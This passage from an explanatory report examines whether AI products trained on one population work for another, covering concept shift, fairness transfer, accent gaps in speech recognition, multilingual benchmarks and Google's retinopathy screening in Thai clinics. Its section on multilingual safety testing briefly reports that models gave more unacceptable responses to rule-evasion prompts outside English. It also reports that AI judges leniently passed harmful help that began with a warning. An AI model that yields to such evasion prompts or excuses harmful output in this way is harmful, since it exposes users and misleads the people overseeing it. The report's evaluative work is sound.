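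These results are the strongest evidence for collecting local labels, but they don't apply equally to every product. Census records contain only a few facts about each person, and Liu and colleagues suspect that missing facts, such as local economic conditions, cause most of the concept shift. They expect less of it in pictures and text, which usually contain most of what a person needs to give the right answer. The count also leaves out moves with small drops. The split counts label shift as concept shift, so some of the 80 percent might be changes in base rates, which a developer can sometimes correct without local labels.

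Liu and colleagues also found some support for the broad-data side. On five well-known data sets, they trained a model on the largest group by sex and race, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. It did nearly as well as a model chosen for the smaller group. In these data, the relationship between a person's record and the outcome was similar across demographic groups but often changed between places, so balancing data by sex and race may do little to prepare a company's product for another country.

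Any concept shift may be concentrated in a few groups of people. Between California and Puerto Rico, the chance of earning more than $50,000 differed most for college graduates in business and education jobs. Liu and colleagues suggest spending the budget for local labels on groups like these instead of spreading it evenly.

### Whether visible differences reveal hidden ones

Supporters of estimation hope, more modestly, that populations with similar records also have similar answers. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), by Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, offers some support for this. They analysed 680 studies from large replication projects in psychology, in which teams at 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses, and examined how well the results at one site predicted those at another.

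Differences in recorded traits, such as participants' ages, did not fully explain why results differed between sites. But when Jin and colleagues put the recorded and unexplained differences on a standard scale, the unexplained difference was usually no larger than the recorded one. A researcher could therefore use the recorded difference as a rough ceiling on the unexplained one, without needing local outcome data. If two sites differed by 0.2 units in their recorded traits, the researcher would allow for up to 0.2 units of unexplained difference and widen the margin of error to match.

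They rightly limit the claim to settings like careful replications, where teams follow the same procedure. The remaining differences are probably many small accidents that affect recorded and unrecorded traits alike. A product that enters a new country can instead face one large difference. China's bus-lane rules changed the right answer for Tesla's cars, and measuring how Chinese streets look would not have set an upper limit on the effect.

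Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) report less encouraging results from American intensive care in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. They used records of 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals. They trained simple models at each of the ten largest hospitals to predict which patients would die, and tested every model at the other nine. AUC fell by a median of 0.018, but it fell by at least 0.065 for a quarter of the hospital pairs and rose for more than a quarter. The loss in performance was only weakly correlated with how much the two hospitals' records differed, so a hospital couldn't have told from the records alone whether another hospital's model would work well on its patients. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues, because an upper limit on the performance gap can hold without predicting the gap's size.

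Singh and colleagues then used an algorithm that looks for patterns of dependence between variables to find what differed between hospitals. The hospital directly affected patients' age and race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements. Race was directly linked to nine clinical variables, four of which also varied directly with the hospital. They infer that the link a model learns between measurements and death at one hospital may not hold for patients of every racial group at another. They treat race largely as a stand-in for differences in care and living conditions. The explanation is plausible but tentative, since they had only 14 clinical variables and a few facts about each hospital, such as its size.

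Pooling hospitals into four large regions reduced the median loss of AUC to just 0.001. This suggests that broader training data helps, but each regional model also had about three times as many training cases as a single-hospital model, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Fairness that doesn't transfer

A product can also be about equally accurate across groups in one population but not in another. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 American patients to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus an "other" category. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point on other American patients and about 13 points on 1,843 patients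 in Colombia.

The researchers tested separately for differences in the patients, in how common each condition was, and in the photographs, and found all three. The Colombian patients were older than the American patients, with a median age of 44 rather than 40. Three conditions differed significantly in frequency even after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The photographs differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. Among older women with one group of harmless growths, for example, the median number of photographs was three in the American data and five in the Colombian data. Correcting for only one of these differences would have left the other two.

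Their second case shows that reducing an accuracy gap in one population can widen it in another. A model predicted which intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would stay longer than three days. The source population was 17,641 patients in medical, surgical and trauma units, and the target population was 10,442 patients in the hospital's cardiac units. In both populations, accuracy differed by about 7 points between the best- and worst-served age groups, but those groups weren't the same. For patients aged 45 to 64, the model was relatively inaccurate in the source units and relatively accurate in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in the source units. This reduced the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

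The broad-data limit based on the worst group's error rate doesn't apply here, because patients aged 45 to 64 have different illnesses in a cardiac unit than in a trauma unit. The tests found no clear change in how length of stay depended on age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatment, so fairness may not carry over to a new population even with little or no concept shift. A company that has equalised results across groups in its original population still needs results by group in the new one.

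Small groups make such results hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues compared the share of deaths the model missed among minority patients with the share it missed among other patients. The median gap was about 9 percentage points when the model moved between hospitals and 4 points when it moved between regions. But one hospital had just 74 minority patients, of whom probably only a few died. The researchers also ignored the direction of each gap when they took the median, so chance alone would produce a figure above zero. Some of the drop from 9 to 4 points may reflect the larger regional samples.

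### When the right answer is a preference

Nobody can look up later whether a chatbot's advice to a grieving person was right. For such chatbots, and for filters that decide what is offensive or polite, the right answer is whatever suits the people who receive it. Concept shift then means that the share of people who prefer a given reply differs between the two populations. If 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another want a secular reply, a chatbot tuned to the first country's majority will give secular replies in both, satisfying 60 percent of people at home and 40 percent abroad. If the share were 50 percent in both countries, the chatbot would perform equally well in each but still disappoint half the people.

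*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people ask language models and which answers they like. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics but were asked to make some conversations about their values or something controversial. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

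Kirk and colleagues sorted 70 percent of the opening messages into 22 topics. Age, sex, birthplace and other traits made some difference to which topics people raised, but a varied group raised each one. Participants differed more in their opinions about what matters in a reply, though only on some points. They largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model's values matching their own at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. A company could therefore carry over its tests of factual accuracy and fluency to new users with more confidence than its tests of tone or moral advice.

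Kirk and colleagues' participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the study probably missed some differences. And because people wrote their own messages, a low rating in one country could mean that people there like different replies or that they asked harder questions. To separate these explanations, people in several countries would need to judge the same replies to the same message.

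*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, translated where necessary, and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, two replies leaned towards opposite values, such as secular and traditional, one was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default. Most people in every country scored near the middle on average, but substantial numbers leaned each way on both main value scales.

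This complicates the case for a separate model in each country. Judging from the survey, a model tuned on American raters would fail many Americans and suit many Brazilians about as well as one tuned in Brazil, though the survey did not involve moving a tuned model from one country to another. Chance also exaggerates the spread within countries, because each participant answered only about seven questions on each scale. Someone who chose among the three written replies at random could easily score 0.35 or 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is balanced. Even so, the survey suggests that a setting each user can change may help more than a national version.

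The survey also found a problem that affects every country. When Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the same requests in English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41 percent of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. If they don't, a panel of simulated users could lean the same way.

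A lack of variety in a model's replies can also spoil a local study. Developers usually have a model write several replies and ask local raters to pick the best. For 60 to 80 percent of requests, a set of four such replies included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that emphasised security over self-expression, so raters who wanted one couldn't choose it. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by training models on choices made by another language model, which always favoured one particular value. When the candidate replies came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the trained models barely changed. When one model was told to write four replies reflecting diverse values, the trained models beat their originals in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. This shows that local labels are of little use if the candidate replies are too alike, but a machine judged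 the comparisons, so it doesn't show that real users would be happier.

Zhang and colleagues used the more varied method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same choice.

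### Data that would settle it for one product

If the right answer depends on human judgement, a company can have raters in both populations label the same few hundred cases. It needs several raters in each, because people in the same country also disagree. The company can interpret the results in the same way as in the hate-speech study described earlier. If panels from different countries disagree no more than random panels drawn from everyone, there is little sign of concept shift. The cases should come from both populations, since cases from the original population alone could leave out the posts or diseases on which the raters would differ. For a chatbot, the replies being labelled also have to differ in the values they express.

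If the answer is an event, such as a default or a death, raters can't supply it. The company needs outcomes for local people, which it can then compare with those of similar people at home using Cai and colleagues' split. In the example with young and old users, the company would need roughly 400 labelled cases from the target population for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 5 points of concept shift, if it already knew the source error rates precisely. A forecast for the next population would be more credible if the split's middle term, which measures concept shift, had been small in several varied populations. If the term is large, the company has reason to look for a missing fact that both places could record, and to train on local outcomes if there isn't one. Recalibration may be enough if the model still ranks people well.

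A lender new to a country cannot buy or look up repayment outcomes there unless a local bank will share its records. Otherwise, it has to make a limited number of loans and wait to see who repays. To learn about the applicants its model would reject, it also has to lend to some of them.

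## Do gaps between groups shrink as models improve?

Companies could avoid much of this local data collection if gaps between groups closed on their own as models grew and were trained on more of the world's speech and writing. Something like this has happened in face recognition, where a few algorithms have no detectable differences between groups. The gaps are harder to close in speech recognition and chatbots, which have to handle a wide range of accents and languages, many of them rare in training data.

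### Smaller gaps, similar ratios

Suppose a product errs on 10 percent of cases in group A and 30 percent in group B, and a new version cuts these rates to 2 and 6 percent. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 4, but group B's error rate is still three times group A's. If the next version cuts the rates to 0.5 and 3 percent, the gap shrinks again, to 2.5 points, but the ratio doubles to six.

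Group B is better off with each version. As with the age-estimation prototypes, the ratio alone is a poor guide to which product to release, but it helps show whether the cause of the gap remains. If the ratio stays at three for several generations, general progress is probably helping both groups in proportion, and nobody has fixed whatever makes the product work less well for group B.

### Speech recognition

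Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says 20 words and the transcript has two wrong and one missing, the rate is 15 percent.

The best-known comparison is from 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on a system for emergency calls in Caribbean accents, gives the average word error rates from that test as 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, a gap of 16 points and a ratio of 1.8. Koenecke and colleagues traced the gap to the part of the software that interprets sounds, not the part that predicts likely words.

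Systems have improved a great deal since then, but the gaps between accents have not reliably closed. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings that the developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, had not used in their own published tests. For each set, it compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

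The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, a collection of accents from the British Isles, the gap widened again with the most recent releases. The newest system's gap was 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period. In the other, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had an error rate about 10 points higher on it than on American English.

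Some newer systems were far worse than older ones. On one set of English sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with MMS, a Meta system designed to cover more than 1,000 languages, than with one of OpenAI's earlier Whisper models. Metzger and colleagues found that when a later system did worse than an earlier one on those sentences, the error rate rose by an average of 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 points for Americans.

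Their convincing explanation is that developers test every new system on standard American English, and so notice if it gets worse, but test other accents only sometimes. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports took any account of accent diversity. A developer who adds languages or tasks can therefore damage performance on Nkore-accented English without finding out.

The study is good evidence that gaps don't shrink automatically, but it probably makes the overall picture look somewhat worse than it is. Metzger and colleagues chose the accent with the worst results in each set, and several of the systems were never meant to be the most accurate at English. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate decline in the gap. A company can also test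 several systems on its own users' accents and choose the best, whether or not it is the newest.

Broad labels such as "African English" are too coarse for that test. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports average error rates as low as 12 to 18 percent for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but two to three times as high for West and North African accents. Most systems had error rates above 40 percent on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands, which a banking app needs to get right.

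Short answers are also hard to transcribe because they give the software little context. *CARB* (2026) found that errors increased with the strength of a speaker's accent, and that word error rates for one-word answers were between 34 and 68 percent. Telling the software what the speaker was responding to generally cut errors by 2 to 8 percent, with the largest gains for one-word answers and stronger accents. But it also made the software more likely to replace a wrong answer with the expected one. In a memory test for dementia, such a system could record a patient's mistake as a correct answer.

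Training on the neglected variety can help far more than a bigger model. *TRIDENT* describes work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois, for which they collected about 43 hours of speech. Whisper Large, used as it came, had a word error rate of 89 percent. The smaller Whisper Medium, after further training on Patois, had a rate of 30 percent. From a series of such experiments they derived a formula for the error rate in percent:

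error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

M is the size of the model and D is the amount of Patois training data. *TRIDENT* concludes that more data helps more than a larger model, but the formula shows only a slight difference. Doubling the data cuts errors by about 17 percent, and doubling the model's size cuts them by about 16 percent. Large reductions therefore require far more data or a much larger model. Halving the error rate with data alone would take about 13 times as much data.

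### Chatbots in different languages

The best evidence that gaps shrink as models improve comes from chatbots. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions translated into 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. The table combines these scores with older figures that Anthropic gave in October 2025 and June 2026. Haiku models are the small, cheap ones.

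| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 94.6 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.4 | 92.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The older figures come from a different translation of the same exam into 14 languages, so small differences between model generations may be due to the translation. The improvement in Yoruba is much too large for the translation to be the main cause.

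Anthropic doesn't give the English scores, but if, for example, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2 both got 90 percent of the English questions right, Opus 4.1 would get 10 percent wrong in English and about 28 percent wrong in Yoruba. Fable 5.2 would get 10 percent wrong in English and about 11 percent wrong in Yoruba. The gap in error rates would have fallen from about 18 percentage points to just over 1, and the ratio of the Yoruba error rate to the English one from about 2.8 to 1.1.

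The ratio may understate the newer model's relative gap between languages, though. Large exams usually contain some questions with a wrong official answer, and a model loses those points in every language. If such questions accounted for 8 of the 10 percentage points of error in English, Fable 5.2's real error rates would be 2 percent in English and about 3.4 percent in Yoruba, a ratio of 1.7. The absolute gap would stay the same.

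The choice of model matters as much as its generation. Haiku 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.1 and scores higher in Yoruba, but its Yoruba score is still 13 percent below its English score, compared with 1.5 percent for Fable 5.2. A company that tests the best model and then releases a cheaper one could bring back most of the gap.

Translated exams also miss much of what people need from a chatbot. A Yoruba speaker who gets the right answer to an American law question may still get a poor answer about Nigerian law. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) says that top models already score near the top on a similar translated exam, which makes it less useful for measuring progress. OpenAI therefore had 261 Indian experts write 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects such as food, law, literature and religion. According to the education site Adda247, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.1 percent on these questions,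 GPT-4o 20.3 percent and GPT-5 34.9 percent.

That is rapid progress, but the low scores don't measure a gap between India and America, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed and there is no matching set of equally hard questions about American life. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement, since OpenAI used GPT-4o in all of the filtering and GPT-5 in only some of it. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

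Translation allows a fairer comparison, because every language can start from the same sentences. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three other models scored the results against the originals. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and grouped the languages by how much text and technical support each has. The trend from the oldest models (May 2024) to the newest (June 2026) was as follows.

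| | Oldest models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Best-resourced languages | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Least-resourced languages | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Absolute gap | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ratio of shortfalls from a perfect score | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The absolute gap shrank by almost a third, but the ratio fell by only about 12 percent. Burkert and colleagues point out that models had little room left to improve in the best-resourced languages, which explains part of the narrowing. Few of the models date from before 2025, so the starting points are uncertain. Even so, the rise from 0.33 to 0.51 is a real gain for speakers of languages such as Kinyarwanda, and the best recent models reach about 0.74.

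Scores still depended heavily on how much text in a language is on the web. Their correlation with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, was 0.86. English makes up 41 percent of that collection and Fijian about 0.0001 percent. This supports the broad-data explanation of the gap, but general progress may not close the gap soon, because developers can't download Fijian text that nobody has put online.

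Other tests had similar results. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 93.0 out of 100 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on sequences of poorly resourced ones. The next-best model scored only 64.4 on the poorly resourced sequences, so a company serving speakers of those languages gains a lot from choosing the right model. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tested whether models follow precise instructions in 14 Indian languages and found that the gap with English generally narrows in larger models but persists.

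Some measured gaps come partly from faults in the tests. In the initial results of *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 did 17.6 percent worse in French than in English, and some models did worse in French than in Swahili or Telugu. Models have seen far more French than Swahili, so these results are unlikely to reflect language ability. The paper warns that translation errors and scoring details can skew such comparisons. A company that finds a surprising gap should have a fluent speaker check the questions before retraining the model.

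A chatbot can also treat people differently in ways that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Anthropic reports that Claude expresses values related to warmth most in Arabic and Hindi, and those related to rigour most in English and Russian. A multiple-choice exam can't show whether users welcome or dislike that.

### LENS and the prompts people actually write

People who share a language still ask chatbots for different things. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on one group's requests and releases it to another. Its method, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data.

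Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and reply from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

- By time, into 12 periods of equal size.
- By type of user, according to how early someone began using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. This gave eight groups with enough data.
- By place, using California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Paris, Moscow, Krasnodar in southern Russia, and Tokyo.

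They paired these groups into 192 settings, each with a source population and a target population. They then fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 sets of source data, which meant training the existing models further to imitate replies from OpenAI's models. This produced 81 fine-tuned models. Each one answered 100 prompts from the target population, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was better than that of the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the target population.

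The table shows average results for the model trained on source data. Overlap is the MAUVE score, which is close to 1 when two sets of prompts are alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

| Populations differ by | Overlap | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

A model tuned on another place's prompts almost never beat one tuned on the target place's own. Its 88 percent loss rate shows how often its answers were judged worse, but not how much worse they were. If a judge would always score the local model's answers 8.1 out of 10 and the other model's 8.0, the other model would lose every comparison with answers only about 1 percent worse. Seegmiller and Preum describe their results as large drops in performance, which a loss rate can't establish.

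The larger model did no better on this measure. When models were tuned in one place and tested in another, the one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost 88.5 percent of comparisons, and the one with 14 billion lost 88.3 percent. This is weak evidence about scale, because doubling a small model is a modest step and each model was compared only with a rival of the same size. The larger model tuned elsewhere may well have given people in Tokyo better answers than the smaller model tuned on Tokyo's prompts. A loss rate, like a ratio of error rates, can stay constant while the product improves for everyone.

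The overlap between sets of prompts didn't predict the losses well. Prompts from different types of user overlapped slightly more than prompts from different time periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high. Tokyo and California had an overlap of 0.54, the same as the average for time periods, but the model tuned on Tokyo's prompts lost 77 percent of comparisons on Californian ones, compared with 44 percent for time periods. Differences between hospitals' records were a similarly poor guide in the intensive-care study described earlier.

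The study's design may explain part of this difference. In the time comparisons, the rival model was trained on all the data up to and including the target period, so much of its data came from the same months as the other model's. In the other comparisons, the rival was trained only on the target group. The models in the time comparisons were therefore more alike, and the results don't establish that a change of users does twice as much harm as the passage of time.

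The differences between places may also be smaller than they look. Of the 72 settings that compare places, 20 pair one American state with another. The average overlap for all 72 was so low that the average for those 20 can't have been above about 0.19. People in Michigan and New York are unlikely to use chatbots so differently. A few heavy users may have dominated the data from some places. Both of the Pennsylvania prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print ask for scripts about college sport, and both Massachusetts prompts ask for "vividly detailed" stories. A model tuned on such data could be learning the habits of one person instead of habits common in the state.

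To help settle this, the researchers could train two control models on different random samples of all users and count how often each one lost. They used random samples to put the overlap scores in context but not the loss rates.

LENS has other limits. It treats each internet address as one user, although families share addresses and people change them. The prompts were meant to be in English, so its results can't be relied on for other languages. OpenAI's models wrote the training replies for every place, and one model judged all the answers, so LENS couldn't detect whether people in Paris and Tokyo prefer different replies to the same prompt.

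The study also didn't test training one model on prompts from all nine places, as Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge, though supporters of broad data would propose that remedy. Large commercial chatbots learn from far more varied data than any model in the study, so the results apply most directly to a company that tunes a small model on its existing customers' requests and then enters a new market.

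### Safety tests in different languages

A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in English may refuse fewer of them in another language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of this by national AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and other countries. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. On average, human reviewers judged 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's.

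Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. A gap of that size can double the rate of unacceptable responses, as it would if 90 percent of responses were acceptable in English and 80 percent in another language. Safeguards were weakest against prompts designed to get around a model's rules, especially outside English. But English wasn't always safest. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

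*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that tested two models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The larger model passed more tests in every language, averaging about 46 percent compared with 23 percent for the smaller one, but only the larger model did better in English than in other languages overall. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by not completing a harmless task.

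The institutes' joint testing exercises can't show whether safety gaps are shrinking, because they used different tasks and models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which reviewed them in November 2026, found no later published exercise. To measure a trend, the institutes would need to run the same tests on successive generations of a model.

They would also need human reviewers in each language. Vij and colleagues found that an AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu, often because it accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In the agent tests, the two AI judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and language, and the judges were usually more lenient. If 10 percent of a model's responses were unsafe in English and 20 percent in Telugu, and the judge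 caught every unsafe response in English but only half of those in Telugu, the developer would see 10 percent in both languages and conclude that the gap had closed.

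## Does the gap lie in the model or in the setting where it is used?

A newer model can close a gap only if the old model caused it. A clinic may also get poor results because its internet connection is slow, its nurses are rushed, its examination room is badly lit or its patients can't afford the trip to a specialist. Researchers who watch products in use argue that many failures blamed on the model have causes like these, and that no test on stored data could have revealed them. Such tests use photographs that somebody has already managed to take and upload, and no patient is waiting for the result.

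Such failures can occur without a change of population. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95 percent accuracy in the lab, but volunteers who asked them for help got worse results than with a Google search. A company that compares a laboratory score from home with results from a clinic abroad could therefore attribute a drop in performance to the new country when the same drop would have occurred at home.

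### Stored photographs from Thailand

The best-documented case is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) says Google developed it on scans from patients in the United States and India. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Its national programme aimed to screen at least 60 percent of people with diabetes but did not reach half in any year.

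*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) tested the model on 25,326 stored photographs from that programme and compared it with 13 local graders, one for each health region. The model detected 97 percent of cases serious enough to refer, while the graders detected 74 percent. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 95.7 percent against the graders' 98.2 percent. The model was also more consistent across regions, detecting at least 88.7 percent of these cases in each one, while the graders' rates ranged from 41.3 to 95.4 percent.

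The model had met the standards of local testing. It performed far better than the smaller eye-disease model described earlier, whose sensitivity fell to 35 percent on new photographs. However, retinal specialists mainly reviewed photographs on which the model and the grader disagreed, so a mistake made by both usually counted as a correct answer. The specialists also checked a sample of the photographs on which the two agreed, and confirmed 96.3 percent of the grades.

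A more important limitation for a clinic is that the accuracy figures leave out unusable photographs. The model, the grader or both judged 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15 percent) too poor to grade. Researchers can reasonably exclude these when measuring how well a model reads a photograph, but a nurse still has to decide what to do for the patient. The stored data therefore indicated that many photographs would be unusable, but included no information about what would happen to the patients.

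### Eleven clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), Google researchers watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using the system. They visited regularly over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Beede and colleagues also recorded how screening worked without AI. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking pictures to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks. Results typically came back one to two weeks after that, whereas the AI system promised a result in less than 10 minutes. Nurses could often tell that an eye was abnormal but not how severe the disease was, and some complained that doctors dismissed their judgement. The nurses hoped the system would help them learn and back up their judgement.

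Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images when used in clinics, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a set standard, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs, and were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in them. Slow internet connections at several clinics also delayed uploads. A nurse at one of these clinics said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

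Rejected photographs can cause more unnecessary referrals than wrong answers do. Suppose the system rejects 20 percent of photographs and, on the rest, has the same 95.7 percent specificity as in the stored test. Of 900 people without referable disease, it rejects 180 and wrongly flags about 31 of the other 720. If the clinic refers both groups, about 211 people make an unnecessary trip. Rejections cause almost six times as many of those trips as wrong answers do, and the effective specificity falls to about 77 percent.

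*AI in the "Real World"* attributes the gap to the training images, which were better than those the clinics could produce. The clinics' screening rooms were also part of the problem. One way to tell whether the model or the clinic is at fault is to show specialists the photographs the model rejects. If they can read them, the model is too strict, and if they can't, the clinic needs better light or a better camera. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues did something similar in the 2018 test, with a sample of photographs on which the model and the local grader disagreed about quality. The specialists agreed with the model 71.5 percent of the time. That suggests many of the photographs were poor, and that a more lenient model would have had to guess. But the model was still wrong about quality in a fair number of cases, and the sample came from archives, not from the 11 clinics.

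In practice, the cause matters less than which remedy is easiest. A developer could add dim and blurred photographs to the training data. Google later wrote in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that training data should reflect real-world variety in data quality as well as in patients. A clinic could buy a blackout curtain to darken the room. Beede's team instead changed the procedure, so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image and the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This required no change to the model but took more of the specialists' time, which was already scarce in Thailand.

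*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* goes further and argues that the system reduced the quality of care. The fieldwork documented delays and unnecessary referrals, but it doesn't establish that claim because it didn't compare patients' health with that of similar patients at clinics without the system. It also found benefits, as nurses could identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

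### The prospective study

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported results for 7,651 patients screened with the system at nine primary care sites in Thailand. In detecting sight-threatening disease, the system was 94.7 percent accurate, compared with 93.5 percent for the retinal specialists who checked its results. The system's sensitivity was 91.4 percent and the specialists' was 84.8 percent. Specificity was about 95 percent for both.

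The system's good accuracy and the problems in the clinics date from roughly the same period, so this result doesn't prove that Google had fixed those problems. The study enrolled patients from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a prospective study of the system's accuracy. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that the system rejected between 8 and 39 percent of images in the prospective study, which is compatible with the field study's figure of more than a fifth. The sites referred 31.5 percent of patients, but that total combines patients with eye disease, unusable photographs or poor eyesight.

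The study also excluded anyone whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph at all, so its results leave out some of the people who are hardest to screen.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted that the system was accurate but called its practical advantages "implied but unproven". They argued that its success would ultimately depend on whether local health services could treat the people it found.

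Suppose a system refers 90 of every 100 people with serious disease, half of those referred see a specialist, and 80 percent of those seen are treated in time. Only 36 of the 100 are then treated in time. Raising the system's sensitivity from 90 to 97 percent would increase that number to about 39, while raising attendance from 50 to 75 percent would increase it to 54.

There is some evidence that AI screening can improve attendance, probably because patients get the result while they are still in the clinic. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye-care provider. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost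 twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. A test on stored photographs would not have shown this benefit, just as it did not show the harm from slow uploads, so the setting can make a product look better as well as worse.

### What has happened since

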